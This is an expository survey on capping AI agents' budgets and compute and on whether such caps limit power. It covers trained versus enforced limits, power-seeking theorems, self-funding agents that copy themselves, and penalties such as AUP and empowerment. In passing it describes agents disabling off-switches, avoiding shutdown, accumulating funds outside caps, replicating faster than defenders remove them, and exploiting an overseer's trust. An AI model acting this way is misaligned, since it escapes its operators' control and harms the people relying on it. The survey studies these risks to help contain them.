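A budget is still easy to enforce. A payment system needs only one comparison to refuse a payment that would take the total past a $100 cap. It is harder to plan the spending so that the agent finishes its task before the money runs out.

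### Trained limits and enforced caps

A cap enforced from outside limits what an agent can do but, unlike a constraint in training, doesn't shape what it prefers to do. An agent that would have spent $10,000 still has that preference when the payment system stops it at $100.

Trained preferences can persist when nothing enforces them. Rajput and Vogelstein applied their limit only in training, then let the model ask questions without a cap. The untrained model asked 0.856 questions per task. After training with a limit of 0.5, it asked about 0.45, with no significant change in the quality of its code. But of the two models they trained with a limit of 0.75, one averaged 0.719 questions, while the other exceeded the limit at 0.782 and wrote better code.

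Lamb and colleagues found that telling an agent its budget was not enough. The larger of their two untrained models was reminded of its budget at every turn but completed only 37% of tasks within the 36-step limit. Penalizing overspending during training raised both the model's success within budget and the share of its runs that stayed within budget, even for some budgets and tasks it hadn't trained on. No method produced perfect compliance, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. *Physical AI* likewise recommends runtime protection, because an agent trained under a constraint may still propose unsafe actions.

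The cutoff can also hinder learning. If the training program halts every run at the limit, every run stays within budget, but this isn't evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. Lamb and colleagues got better results by letting runs continue past the limit and giving no reward to those that did. On average, this method's success rate within budget was 3.33 percentage points below the best method's at each budget, compared with 7.56 points for training with a cutoff.

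The size of the penalty affects what the agent learns to prefer. In one method, the penalty for overspending can't exceed 1, the same as the reward for completing the task. An agent that overspends and succeeds therefore never scores lower than one that stays within budget and fails. A fixed score of −1 for any overspending reverses this preference. This fixed score generally gave the best compliance, but its success rate was 6 points below the best on average, perhaps because the agents became hesitant near the limit.

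*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the penalty on costs after training, using the costs the agent actually incurs. This should help when conditions change, but the penalty may rise too late to prevent one very expensive action because it responds to past costs.

An enforced cap holds regardless of what the agent has learned, as long as the meter is complete and up to date. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap with planning for agents that buy information from tools with known prices. When the agents merely received a spending report after each call, strong models often exceeded the budget by retrying repeatedly. More advanced reasoning models complied better but became too cautious and completed fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

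The system simulates the rest of the agent's plan before each call and blocks the call if the predicted cost is too high. To allow for retries, it divides a tool's price by the estimated chance of success, so a $2 call that works half the time counts as $4. These predictions can be wrong. The guarantee comes from a simpler rule, which blocks any call that costs more than the money left.

Even a strict cap limits only what its designer counts as a cost. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent separate budgets for tool calls and tokens, but counts only successful calls against the tool budget, so only the token budget would stop an agent stuck in a loop of failing calls.

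### When does a cap on cost limit the harm?

Suppose a cap works perfectly and the recorded cost never exceeds d. This limits the harm only if there is a known function f such that, for any policy the agent could find,

harm ≤ f(recorded cost).

This requirement is the bounding condition. If it holds, and f rises with the cost, a cap of d limits the harm to f(d).

A speed limit caps the kinetic energy a vehicle can bring to a crash. A vehicle of mass m moving at speed v carries ½mv² of kinetic energy, so a 1,500 kg vehicle held to 10 m/s carries at most ½ × 1,500 × 10² = 75,000 joules, or 75 kJ. This maximum doesn't depend on who the driver is or what they intend, so a road engineer can design a barrier to absorb 75 kJ without knowing either. Raising the limit to 20 m/s raises the maximum to 300 kJ. The limit doesn't cap injuries, and a pedestrian can still die in a collision at 10 m/s.

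A cap on network requests has no such formula. Because a single request can expose an administrator's password, f would have to be as large for one request as for a million.

The condition has to hold for any policy. A close match in past records isn't enough, because training rewards an agent for reducing the recorded cost, and the agent may do so without reducing whatever the cost stands for. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on task success alone made about one app call per step, while agents trained to respect a budget made about 1.9 when they had only ten steps. Making more calls per step was harmless, and the agents' instructions had advised it, but an operator who assumed one call per step would have underestimated the number of calls by almost half.

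A cap can also satisfy the condition for one route to a harm but not for another. Suppose an agent tries to guess a password chosen at random from 10 billion possibilities. With 1,000 attempts, its chance of success is at most one in 10 million, however cleverly it guesses. A cap on login attempts therefore bounds the risk from guessing, but not the risk that the agent finds the password in a configuration file and logs in on its first attempt.

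Spending and compute caps fall between the speed limit and the request count. A hard spending limit bounds the money that leaves the account, so f(d) is d, or slightly more if the system checks the total after each payment. It doesn't bound what the agent does with its purchases, and a few dollars are enough to register a web address for a fraud. A compute cap bounds harm that needs a lot of computation, such as training a large model or running thousands of copies of an agent at once. This bound loosens over time because better software reduces the computation a task needs, so a cap that ruled out a task one year may allow it the next.

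### Agents that stop when the money runs out

A hard budget can also change which risks an agent takes. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues study this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), using a model called a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, gains add to the agent's budget, losses reduce it, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero.

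The budget can't go below zero, so a $100 loss takes only $10 from an agent with $10 left. With a budget of b, a payoff of R counts as max(−b, R). The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these payoffs over a fixed number of rounds, with no built-in preference for or against risk.

The rule that ends the game pulls the agent in two directions. Gambles look better than they are, because the agent doesn't feel the whole loss. But running out of money also costs it every future round, which is a reason for care. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove results about which effect wins:

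- With a large budget, the agent picks the action with the best average payoff. It is enough for the budget to cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to pick the action that is most likely to keep it in the game, even if another pays better on average.
- With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to gamble.

They illustrate the gambling case with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user has 10 points of satisfaction left with one round to go. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, which raises its average gain to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so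 it gives the detailed answer.

The principal (the user or whoever else the agent is acting for) may have to bear the other 90 points of the loss. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the agent would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can instead raise the reward for a safer action, as long as that action can't lead to any of the same outcomes as the risky one. The designer can also make the agent plan over more rounds, so that it has more to lose by running out of points.

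Their other example is a game with two coins. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. Over three rounds, an agent that plays perfectly expects to finish with $6.875 if it starts with the gold coin and $6.50 if it starts with the silver one, so it starts with gold. If the principal has to pay the agent's debts, the same strategy leaves the principal with $1.25 on average, compared with a guaranteed $4 from choosing silver every time.

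Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the game on five language models. Given plenty of time to think, all three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold first in the three-round game, and the two models without extended reasoning chose silver. All five chose silver when the game had ten rounds, and the reasoning models also switched to silver when told to answer quickly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe this test as qualitative, and the models' explanations only partly support the researchers' theory. In the three-round game, o3's reasoning included the fact that its balance couldn't fall below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose gold, but its explanation had a loss leaving it with −$9.

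The model best fits an agent whose gains refill its budget, such as one that trades with a fixed sum. An agent with a token cap cannot earn tokens back, but it can still reach a point where it has nothing to lose. When Lamb and colleagues gave runs that went over budget a score of zero, failed runs within budget also scored zero, so an agent about to fail had no reason to stop. A score of −1 for overspending gave the agent a reason to stop.

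In the coin game, an agent with a budget of $1 can lose more than $1 of the principal's money, because it can place a bet that it can't cover. McMahan and Zhu's rule of judging each action by the most it could cost would prevent this. The agent could not use the gold coin until it had $10, so it would choose silver in all three rounds and finish with $4, which is also the best result for the principal. The operator can apply this rule because the most a gold coin can lose is known before the flip.

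## Does limiting an agent's resources limit its power?

An agent's power is harder to cap than the loss from a bet on a coin flip. Limiting an agent's money or computing time restricts what it can use now, and the operator usually hopes the limit will also restrict what the agent could do later.

### What an agent cannot do without resources

An agent needs resources to carry out nearly any plan. For example, it needs a machine to run a second copy of itself and money to buy advertising. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, calls this a "hard resource constraint". It argues that because any agent with goals needs resources, whoever controls those resources has leverage over what the agent does. Computing power is especially useful as leverage because an agent stops running without it and can keep benefiting from more of it, by running more copies, reasoning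 for longer and keeping more in memory.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a formal version of the argument. Let Π₁ be the set of policies an agent can follow without some resource and Π₂ the set it can follow with it. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁ and nothing else changes, then

best value achievable in Π₂ ≥ best value achievable in Π₁.

Conversely, taking options away never improves the best outcome the agent can reach, whatever its goal. But a cap can remove thousands of options without changing that outcome, if the best option remains. The result also doesn't account for the time it takes to gather resources or the response this can provoke from other people.

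### Slow hardware and a million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed resource limits in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI systems far more capable than people. A post from the IEET, a technology think tank, describes his four ways of limiting what such a system can do: boxing (confining it), incentive design, stunting and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). Stunting is the closest to a resource cap. An operator might run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict the information it receives.

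*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, describes his worry that nobody will know how much to stunt an AI so that it stays useful but can't improve itself beyond its operator's control. According to the notes, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. The problem is milder for the agents that companies use now. For example, an operator can set the cap for processing invoices slightly above last month's cost.

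Bostrom argues that giving the system a modest goal, one that it can finish, may not be enough to avoid the problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and is 99.99% sure that it counted correctly. For $1,000 it could buy better sensors, count again and become 99.999% sure. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the recount is worth 0.00009. That is a tiny gain, but the goal gives the agent no reason to save the $1,000. It could then buy still better sensors, or more computers to check its reasoning. Bostrom calls this failure infrastructure profusion, which *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, summarises as redirecting most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. Bostrom adds that an agent content with a 95% chance of success could still pick a resource-heavy plan, because its goal gives it no reason to prefer one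 that uses less.

The argument assumes an agent that pursues any improvement, however small. A bounded goal doesn't replace a cap for such an agent, because the shadow price of its budget never falls to zero. But a small price on spending would help a lot. If each dollar spent counted as a loss of one ten-millionth of the task's value, the recount would cost 0.0001 of that value and the agent would skip it.

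### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the informal idea of power into a quantity for Markov decision processes. They call it POWER. To find the POWER of a state, one imagines giving the agent a goal at random, works out how much reward it could collect from that state if it acted perfectly, and averages the answer over many goals. In symbols,

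POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution.
- V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest expected total reward the agent can collect under R if it starts in state s. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.
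- R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step, because γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Suppose the agent can move from s to any of k lasting outcomes, meaning states where it then stays for good. Their rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best plan is to move to the outcome with the highest reward, x, and stay there. This earns R(s) + γx + γ²x + …, and after the subtraction and the scaling, only x is left. POWER is therefore the average of the highest of k random draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so the average is

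∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

POWER is 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine. As the number of outcomes k grows, POWER approaches 1 but never reaches it, and each extra outcome adds less than the one before.

### A $1 purchase and a $90 purchase

An agent that can only finish its report and stop has one lasting outcome and a POWER of 0.5. If it spends $1 to open an account on an online marketplace, it has nine lasting outcomes instead of one, and its POWER rises to 0.9. If it instead spends $90 on processing time for tonight's calculation, the time is used up by morning and the agent has the same single outcome as before, so its POWER is still 0.5. A $50 cap would block the $90 purchase and allow the $1 one.

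Actions that spend more therefore don't always bring more power. Spending also doesn't satisfy the bounding condition in any useful way. An agent that starts at 0.5 can gain at most another 0.5, and here a single dollar buys 0.4. Any function f that covered this purchase would have to allow four-fifths of the largest possible gain on a budget of one dollar.

A spending cap limits power better when nothing useful is cheap. If each extra outcome cost at least $1,000, a budget of $3,000 could raise k from one to at most four, and POWER to at most 0.8. Plans that involve training a large model have similarly high costs. But the operator has to know that there is no cheaper route, which is hard to know on a company network, where one stolen password can open many systems.

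POWER also has oddities as a measure. Under the assumptions in the example, nine ways to file a report count as much as nine ways to shut down a hospital. The result also depends on which goals are averaged. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. These oddities matter more for penalising an agent that gains power than for showing that price is a poor guide to power.

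### Money that comes in

An agent's holdings depend on money coming in as well as money going out:

holdings tomorrow = holdings today + earnings − spending.

A spending cap restricts only what an agent spends, so the agent can still accumulate money. An agent that may spend $100 a day and earns $150 a day will have $1,500 after 30 days if it spends its whole allowance, and $4,500 if it spends nothing. This accumulation isn't very alarming while the money stays in the capped account, because the agent would need 45 days to spend $4,500. The cap protects much less if the agent can keep its earnings somewhere the cap doesn't apply, or if its holdings give it influence without being spent.

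*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose wallet held a joke cryptocurrency named GOAT. The agent promoted GOAT online, and the value of its holding rose to over $1 million. A spending limit would have done little to prevent this gain, because it came from publicity.

Banks can freeze an account or halt a payment, but in general no single party can stop a cryptocurrency transfer, because cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, controls the money. If the agent has the only key, there is no obvious place to enforce a cap. Marino and Juels say authorities can still exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and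 through companies that keep keys for their customers. An agent could look for exchanges with lax checks, but issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) can freeze funds, and Marino and Juels concede that limits like these reduce the danger.

Marino and Juels want researchers to explore safeguards that include limits on funding and spending, and wallets that need a human's signature. A funding limit directly restricts how much an agent holds. Spending limits are also worth having, especially since nobody can normally reverse a blockchain payment. One agent, Lobstar Wilde, meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A cap of $1,000 on each transfer would have prevented this if the system enforcing it valued the tokens correctly.

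### Agents that pay their own way

If an agent earns enough to cover its costs, the operator can no longer stop it by ending its allowance. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study how this might come about. At the first of their four levels, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and

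expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts,

with everything measured over the same period. At the third level it can also copy itself to new machines, and at the fourth it can revise its own strategies and code as conditions change.

Some developers want to build agents that fund themselves. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system in which agents pay their own running costs, rent processors and hire other agents for specialised tasks. It treats dependence on human sponsors as a limitation to remove, but operators who cap an agent's resources rely on that dependence to limit what the agent can do.

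There is little evidence so far that agents can support themselves for long. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents had low success rates, such as 2.5%. Models have improved a lot since, so that figure is probably out of date. They also cite a developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One cheap model reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that rate the blog would have made $32, before the cost of tools, storage and failed attempts, and one good week reported by the developer doesn't show that the business would last. Qu and colleagues accept that economic difficulty explains why fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet, but they expect it to delay such agents rather than prevent them, since an agent only has to be profitable at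 something narrow.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking for approval, but this is automation, which programs could already do through ordinary financial services, and an administrator can still switch off the server. Qu and colleagues agree that, at their second level, whoever controls the host machine can stop the agent by shutting the machine down, however much money the agent has.

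At the third level, shutting down one machine isn't enough. Qu and colleagues say that a family of copies persists when it starts new copies faster than defenders remove them. If three appear each day and defenders remove two, the family grows by one a day. Somebody has to pay for each new machine, so a cap on the wallet that pays would slow the copying. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet or part of their income with their developer, because developers want the money. If the wallet is fully shared, the developer can hinder the copies by withdrawing the funds, but the developer loses that control if each copy has its own wallet.

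### Knowledge, trust and influence

Agents can also become more powerful without buying anything. For example, an agent might persuade an administrator to grant it wider access, using only a few cents' worth of tokens. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of the reading group's notes, lists six abilities that Bostrom thought could help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Only the last is mainly about earning money, although hacking can also be used to steal it.

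Turner and colleagues extend their measure to agents that don't act perfectly, which shows how knowledge adds to power. They imagine an agent with five possible final states that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It acts at random, so with the uniform rewards used above it averages 1/2. When it has learned how to reach three of the five, it can choose the best of three and averages 3/4. When it knows how to reach all five, it averages 5/6. Its surroundings haven't changed, and it has bought nothing. Learning uses processing time, so a tight compute budget would slow it down, but an hour of compute costs the same whether the agent learns something important or nothing.

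Trust is even harder to count in a budget. Suppose an assistant pays a firm's invoices for six months without an error, and the manager gradually stops checking them. The assistant can now send money without anyone looking. The spending record shows ordinary payments, and the assistant's permissions are the same as on the first day, because only the manager's habits have changed. A cap on each payment would still limit the damage from any one of them, which is a good reason to keep the cap after the assistant has earned the manager's trust.

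### Small gains that last

Many caps reset, but what an agent acquires under them can remain. Under a daily cap, the spending count returns to zero at midnight, while the accounts the agent opened that day stay open. An agent with a limit of $10 a day that spends $1 of it each day on one more lasting outcome, such as an open account, would have 30 of them after 30 days without exceeding its limit.

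| Day | Total spent | Lasting outcomes | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | $1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | $3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | $8 | 9 | 0.90 |

The agent never comes near its daily limit. A lifetime limit of $3 would stop it at 0.8, but an agent that needs $5 a day for ordinary work would use up that limit on the first day. A lifetime limit covering a year of such work would be $1,825, enough for hundreds of $1 accounts.

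Daily caps work much better on things the agent has to rent than on things it can buy and keep, because they limit how much it can hold at once as well as how much it spends. If a server costs $20 a day and disappears when the payments stop, an agent with a $100 daily limit can never have more than five at once.

Cryptocurrency makes it easier for a single payment to have lasting effects. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically, and usually nobody can change or delete it once it is deployed. Marino and Juels describe how an agent could use one to offer a bounty for a crime. The offer could keep attracting people after the agent was shut down. A spending cap limits how much the agent can put into the contract, but doesn't cancel an offer the agent has already made.

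### Do agents tend to seek power?

These gaps matter less if agents have no tendency to gather power. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one lasting outcome and the right path leads to two. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The reward of 3 is on the left in two of them and on the right in four, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up should go right in four of the six. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with a single outcome, so the same reasoning suggests that optimal agents will tend to avoid it.

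This result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. "Most" also means most ways of rearranging the rewards, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. Even for optimal agents, more POWER isn't always better. In one of their examples, one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second path is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

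An operator therefore can't use the theorem to calculate how often a trained agent will overreach or how tight its cap should be. This limitation doesn't affect the case for using caps to limit accidents, since an agent stuck in a retry loop isn't seeking power. The detour example also gives a modest reason to expect caps to help. If gaining extra options requires a detour, making that detour use up more of the agent's budget should deter the agent more often.

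In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the general argument more directly. Like Thorstad, he points out that a resource can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more than the wealth. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to gather resources.

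To see how often pursuing resources would be rational, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. If the choice is whether to take extra computing power, the chance that the agent prefers to take it is 50%, however useful computing power is in general. He allows the agent to care about what it does as well as where it ends up, which he thinks is more realistic than the usual assumption in work such as that of Turner and colleagues.

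Gallow does find some biases in sequences of decisions, including one towards options that leave more choices for later. If the agent can take the first of five prizes or wait for the others, and none has better prospects than the rest, it has only a one in five chance of wanting the first prize most, so it will probably wait. But having more choices doesn't necessarily mean having more resources, or even surviving. In Gallow's example, the bias favours a round of Russian roulette, after which the agent gets the same offer again if it lives, over a safe option that ends the game.

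If Gallow is right, there is less reason to assume that every capable agent will hoard money, and a spending cap guards against a weaker tendency than Bostrom feared. The bias he does find concerns future choices, which depend more on access than on money, so an operator worried about it should focus more on which permissions and accounts the agent can obtain. His point about wealth also supports using caps to make resources harder to acquire. An agent that would accept extra computing power for free might not bother if it had to wait a day for approval.

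*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which is a separate matter from whether it gathers resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Thorstad extends his doubts about the permanent disempowerment of humanity to the theorems. His objection does little to undermine ordinary caps, which guard against smaller excesses, such as an agent taking $500 of computing time for a $50 job.

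Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the idea may predict little, because one often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. An operator who knows the task can at least judge which accounts and permissions would be useful for other purposes. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A spending cap would be weak protection against such an agent, which could probably earn its own money or persuade someone to raise the cap.

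## Could an estimate of power serve as the cost instead?

If a $1 account can bring an agent more power than $90 of processing time, an operator might want to penalize gains in power directly. The cost constraint would then use an estimate of power instead of dollars or requests, and the agent would lose some reward each time it increased what it could do later. A perfect estimate would come close to satisfying the bounding condition by definition, because the recorded cost would measure the same change in the agent's position that the operator fears.

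Estimates of power are far from perfect in practice, and an operator should hold each one to the same four requirements. It must be possible to compute on a real network or market. It shouldn't change much with the designer's choice of baseline or set of goals. The agent shouldn't be able to lower the estimate while keeping its power, and the estimate should stay low for ordinary work.

### Paying for changed options

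Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty meant to limit the harm from badly written rewards. A factory robot might break expensive equipment because nobody thought to penalise doing so, and correcting the reward afterwards doesn't mend the equipment. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, but broken equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve. AUP therefore penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. Turner and colleagues expect this to preserve its ability to pursue the goal that the designers should have written.

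The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. The set need not include the goal the designer really wants.
2. For each goal, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total future reward it could collect under that goal by taking action a in state s and then pursuing the goal as well as possible.
3. The agent compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
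4. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total it could collect after doing nothing. A multiplier λ sets how heavily the result counts against the task's reward R.

In symbols,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Because the formula ignores signs, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind, since an agent penalized only for losses could disable its off-switch without penalty.

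Suppose an office agent has to write a report, and its designer picks three auxiliary goals. The numbers below are invented, and λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments.

| Value of each auxiliary goal after the action | Do nothing | Write the report | Open an administrator account | Delete the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any file quickly | 20 | 19 | 24 | 12 |
| Message every customer | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
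| Keep old records available | 16 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Total change | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Penalty (0.67 × change ÷ 40) | 0 | 0.017 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The account and the deletion have the same cost, although the account adds abilities and the deletion destroys them. If the account would speed up the report by an amount worth 0.3, the agent is better off without the account.

But the agent's decision depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. With "keep old records available" as the only auxiliary goal, the change is 4 out of 16, the penalty falls to about 0.17, and the agent opens the account.

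### Crates, vases and green cells

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. In each, the agent could cause a different side effect that its reward didn't cover: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pedestrian, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the conveyor belt to break, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learner got the best outcome in two of the five worlds. AUP got it in all five when it used 30 random goals and a perfect model of the map to look nine steps ahead, and in the crate world five random goals were enough.

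Without the model, AUP failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues explain this with an example in which the only auxiliary goal is staying on, and each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch a step later. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Looking further ahead corrects the error, but only for an agent that can predict what its surroundings will do.

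The agent's behavior also depended on the baseline used for comparison. When the researchers compared the present with the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet to preserve that state. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt to avoid being penalized further for the rescue. They settled on a new comparison with doing nothing at each step, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the same baseline for similar reasons.

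A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the side-effect score recorded how much it disturbed green ones. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard training method, which had no penalty:

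| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, new cells appearing at random | 39% | Higher (111%) |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results are good for a penalty that included no information about green cells. But they concern effects on fragile surroundings, and only the off-switch world tested anything like power-seeking. AUP achieved them with one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. Four or eight goals did worse, the reverse of the gridworld finding, and the researchers said they couldn't explain why.

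AUP's penalty can outweigh the reward for useful work. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and removed every other ability, so the penalty was exactly λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never collected its reward of 1. In SafeLife, an agent with a high λ stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does its job, which is sensible in a simulator. They also warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training, so this is a poor way to tune an agent on a live network.

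*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects only the agent's own options. An operator worried about an agent's power may want that focus, but the agent incurs no penalty for hurting somebody if its own options stay the same. The original argument for AUP partly answers this objection by saying that serious damage usually affects many goals, and the agent walked around the pedestrian without a rule telling it to. But in 2020 the researchers conceded that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

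In markets, unlike in the gridworlds, the penalty can discourage caution. A trading agent that holds a large, risky position and does nothing incurs no penalty, however the position's value changes. Selling half of it would free money for other uses, so the agent would be penalized for the cautious choice. Somebody would have to define a better default than inaction, and that default would differ from one position to the next.

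Later work has kept the form of the penalty more than the quantities it measures. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt it to language-model agents by comparing overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default. They made this change because the original penalty requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set λ and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur.

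### How far actions determine the future

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about its future state. If each of four actions reliably leads to a different room, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same room, or each leads to a room picked at random, it is zero. Calculating empowerment requires no auxiliary goals.

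Researchers proposed in 2016 that an agent might avoid side effects by keeping its empowerment low. Turner and colleagues objected in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment depends on how the designer encodes the actions. An agent that can submit a whole password in one action may get a different score from one that types it letter by letter, even though both gain the same access.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built a version for agents that read and write text. They measure the influence an agent's actual choices have, not the most it could have. For an action a in state s and a later state s\*, the score is the average of

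log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) ÷ P(s\* | s)],

which is how much better one can predict the later state after learning the action. If an agent takes two doors equally often and each leads to its own room, learning the action raises the probability of the right room from 1/2 to 1, which is worth 1 bit.

Nobody can list every state of a website, so their estimator, EELMA, learns from recorded runs. It turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers and trains two networks to pick out which later observation followed, among decoys from other runs. One network takes only the current observation as input, and the other also takes the action. The difference between their scores estimates the action's influence. In a text gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could compute the true values directly, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.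 Asking a language model to estimate empowerment from a written definition instead gave values 10 to 25 times too high.

The researchers then tried EELMA on WebArena, a set of mock websites, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model. Empowerment rose with task performance on three of the four sites (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. Across all the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39. In a customer-service test, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment scores on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest model had the highest score because it invented invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages.

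In the experiment most relevant to access, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them to reach a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate of empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. The gap was clear for passwords alone, but could have been chance for usernames. EELMA was given no indication that logging in mattered, so this is some evidence that it can detect a gain in access that no designer listed in advance.

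An empowerment estimate doesn't show whether the agent's access was allowed. The instructions in this test told the agent where to find the credentials, but a stolen password would open the same panel. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't imply power-seeking and propose the measure as a first screen. They also note that it doesn't measure influence over what people believe and decide, which an agent would use to win an administrator's trust.

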